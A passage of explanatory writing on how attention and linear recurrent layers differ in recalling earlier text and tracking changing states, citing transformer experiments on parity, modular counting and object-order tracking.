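Attention can look back at earlier words, so it may still find a name that the recurrent state has lost. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) argues for combining attention with linear recurrent layers, since some of these layers can track changing symbols better than transformers but have more trouble recalling details from a long text. Access to earlier words probably helped Jamba withstand the seven phrases.

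The order of the cups after 500 swaps doesn't appear in the text unless someone writes it down, so attention would have to compute it from the swaps. When Chung and colleagues tested a transformer on their tasks, it learned parity and counting modulo 6 at the training length but failed on longer sequences, and it never learned to track the order of three objects.

Even when the text contains everything needed to correct an error, a model may not use it, as in Serval's counting experiment.
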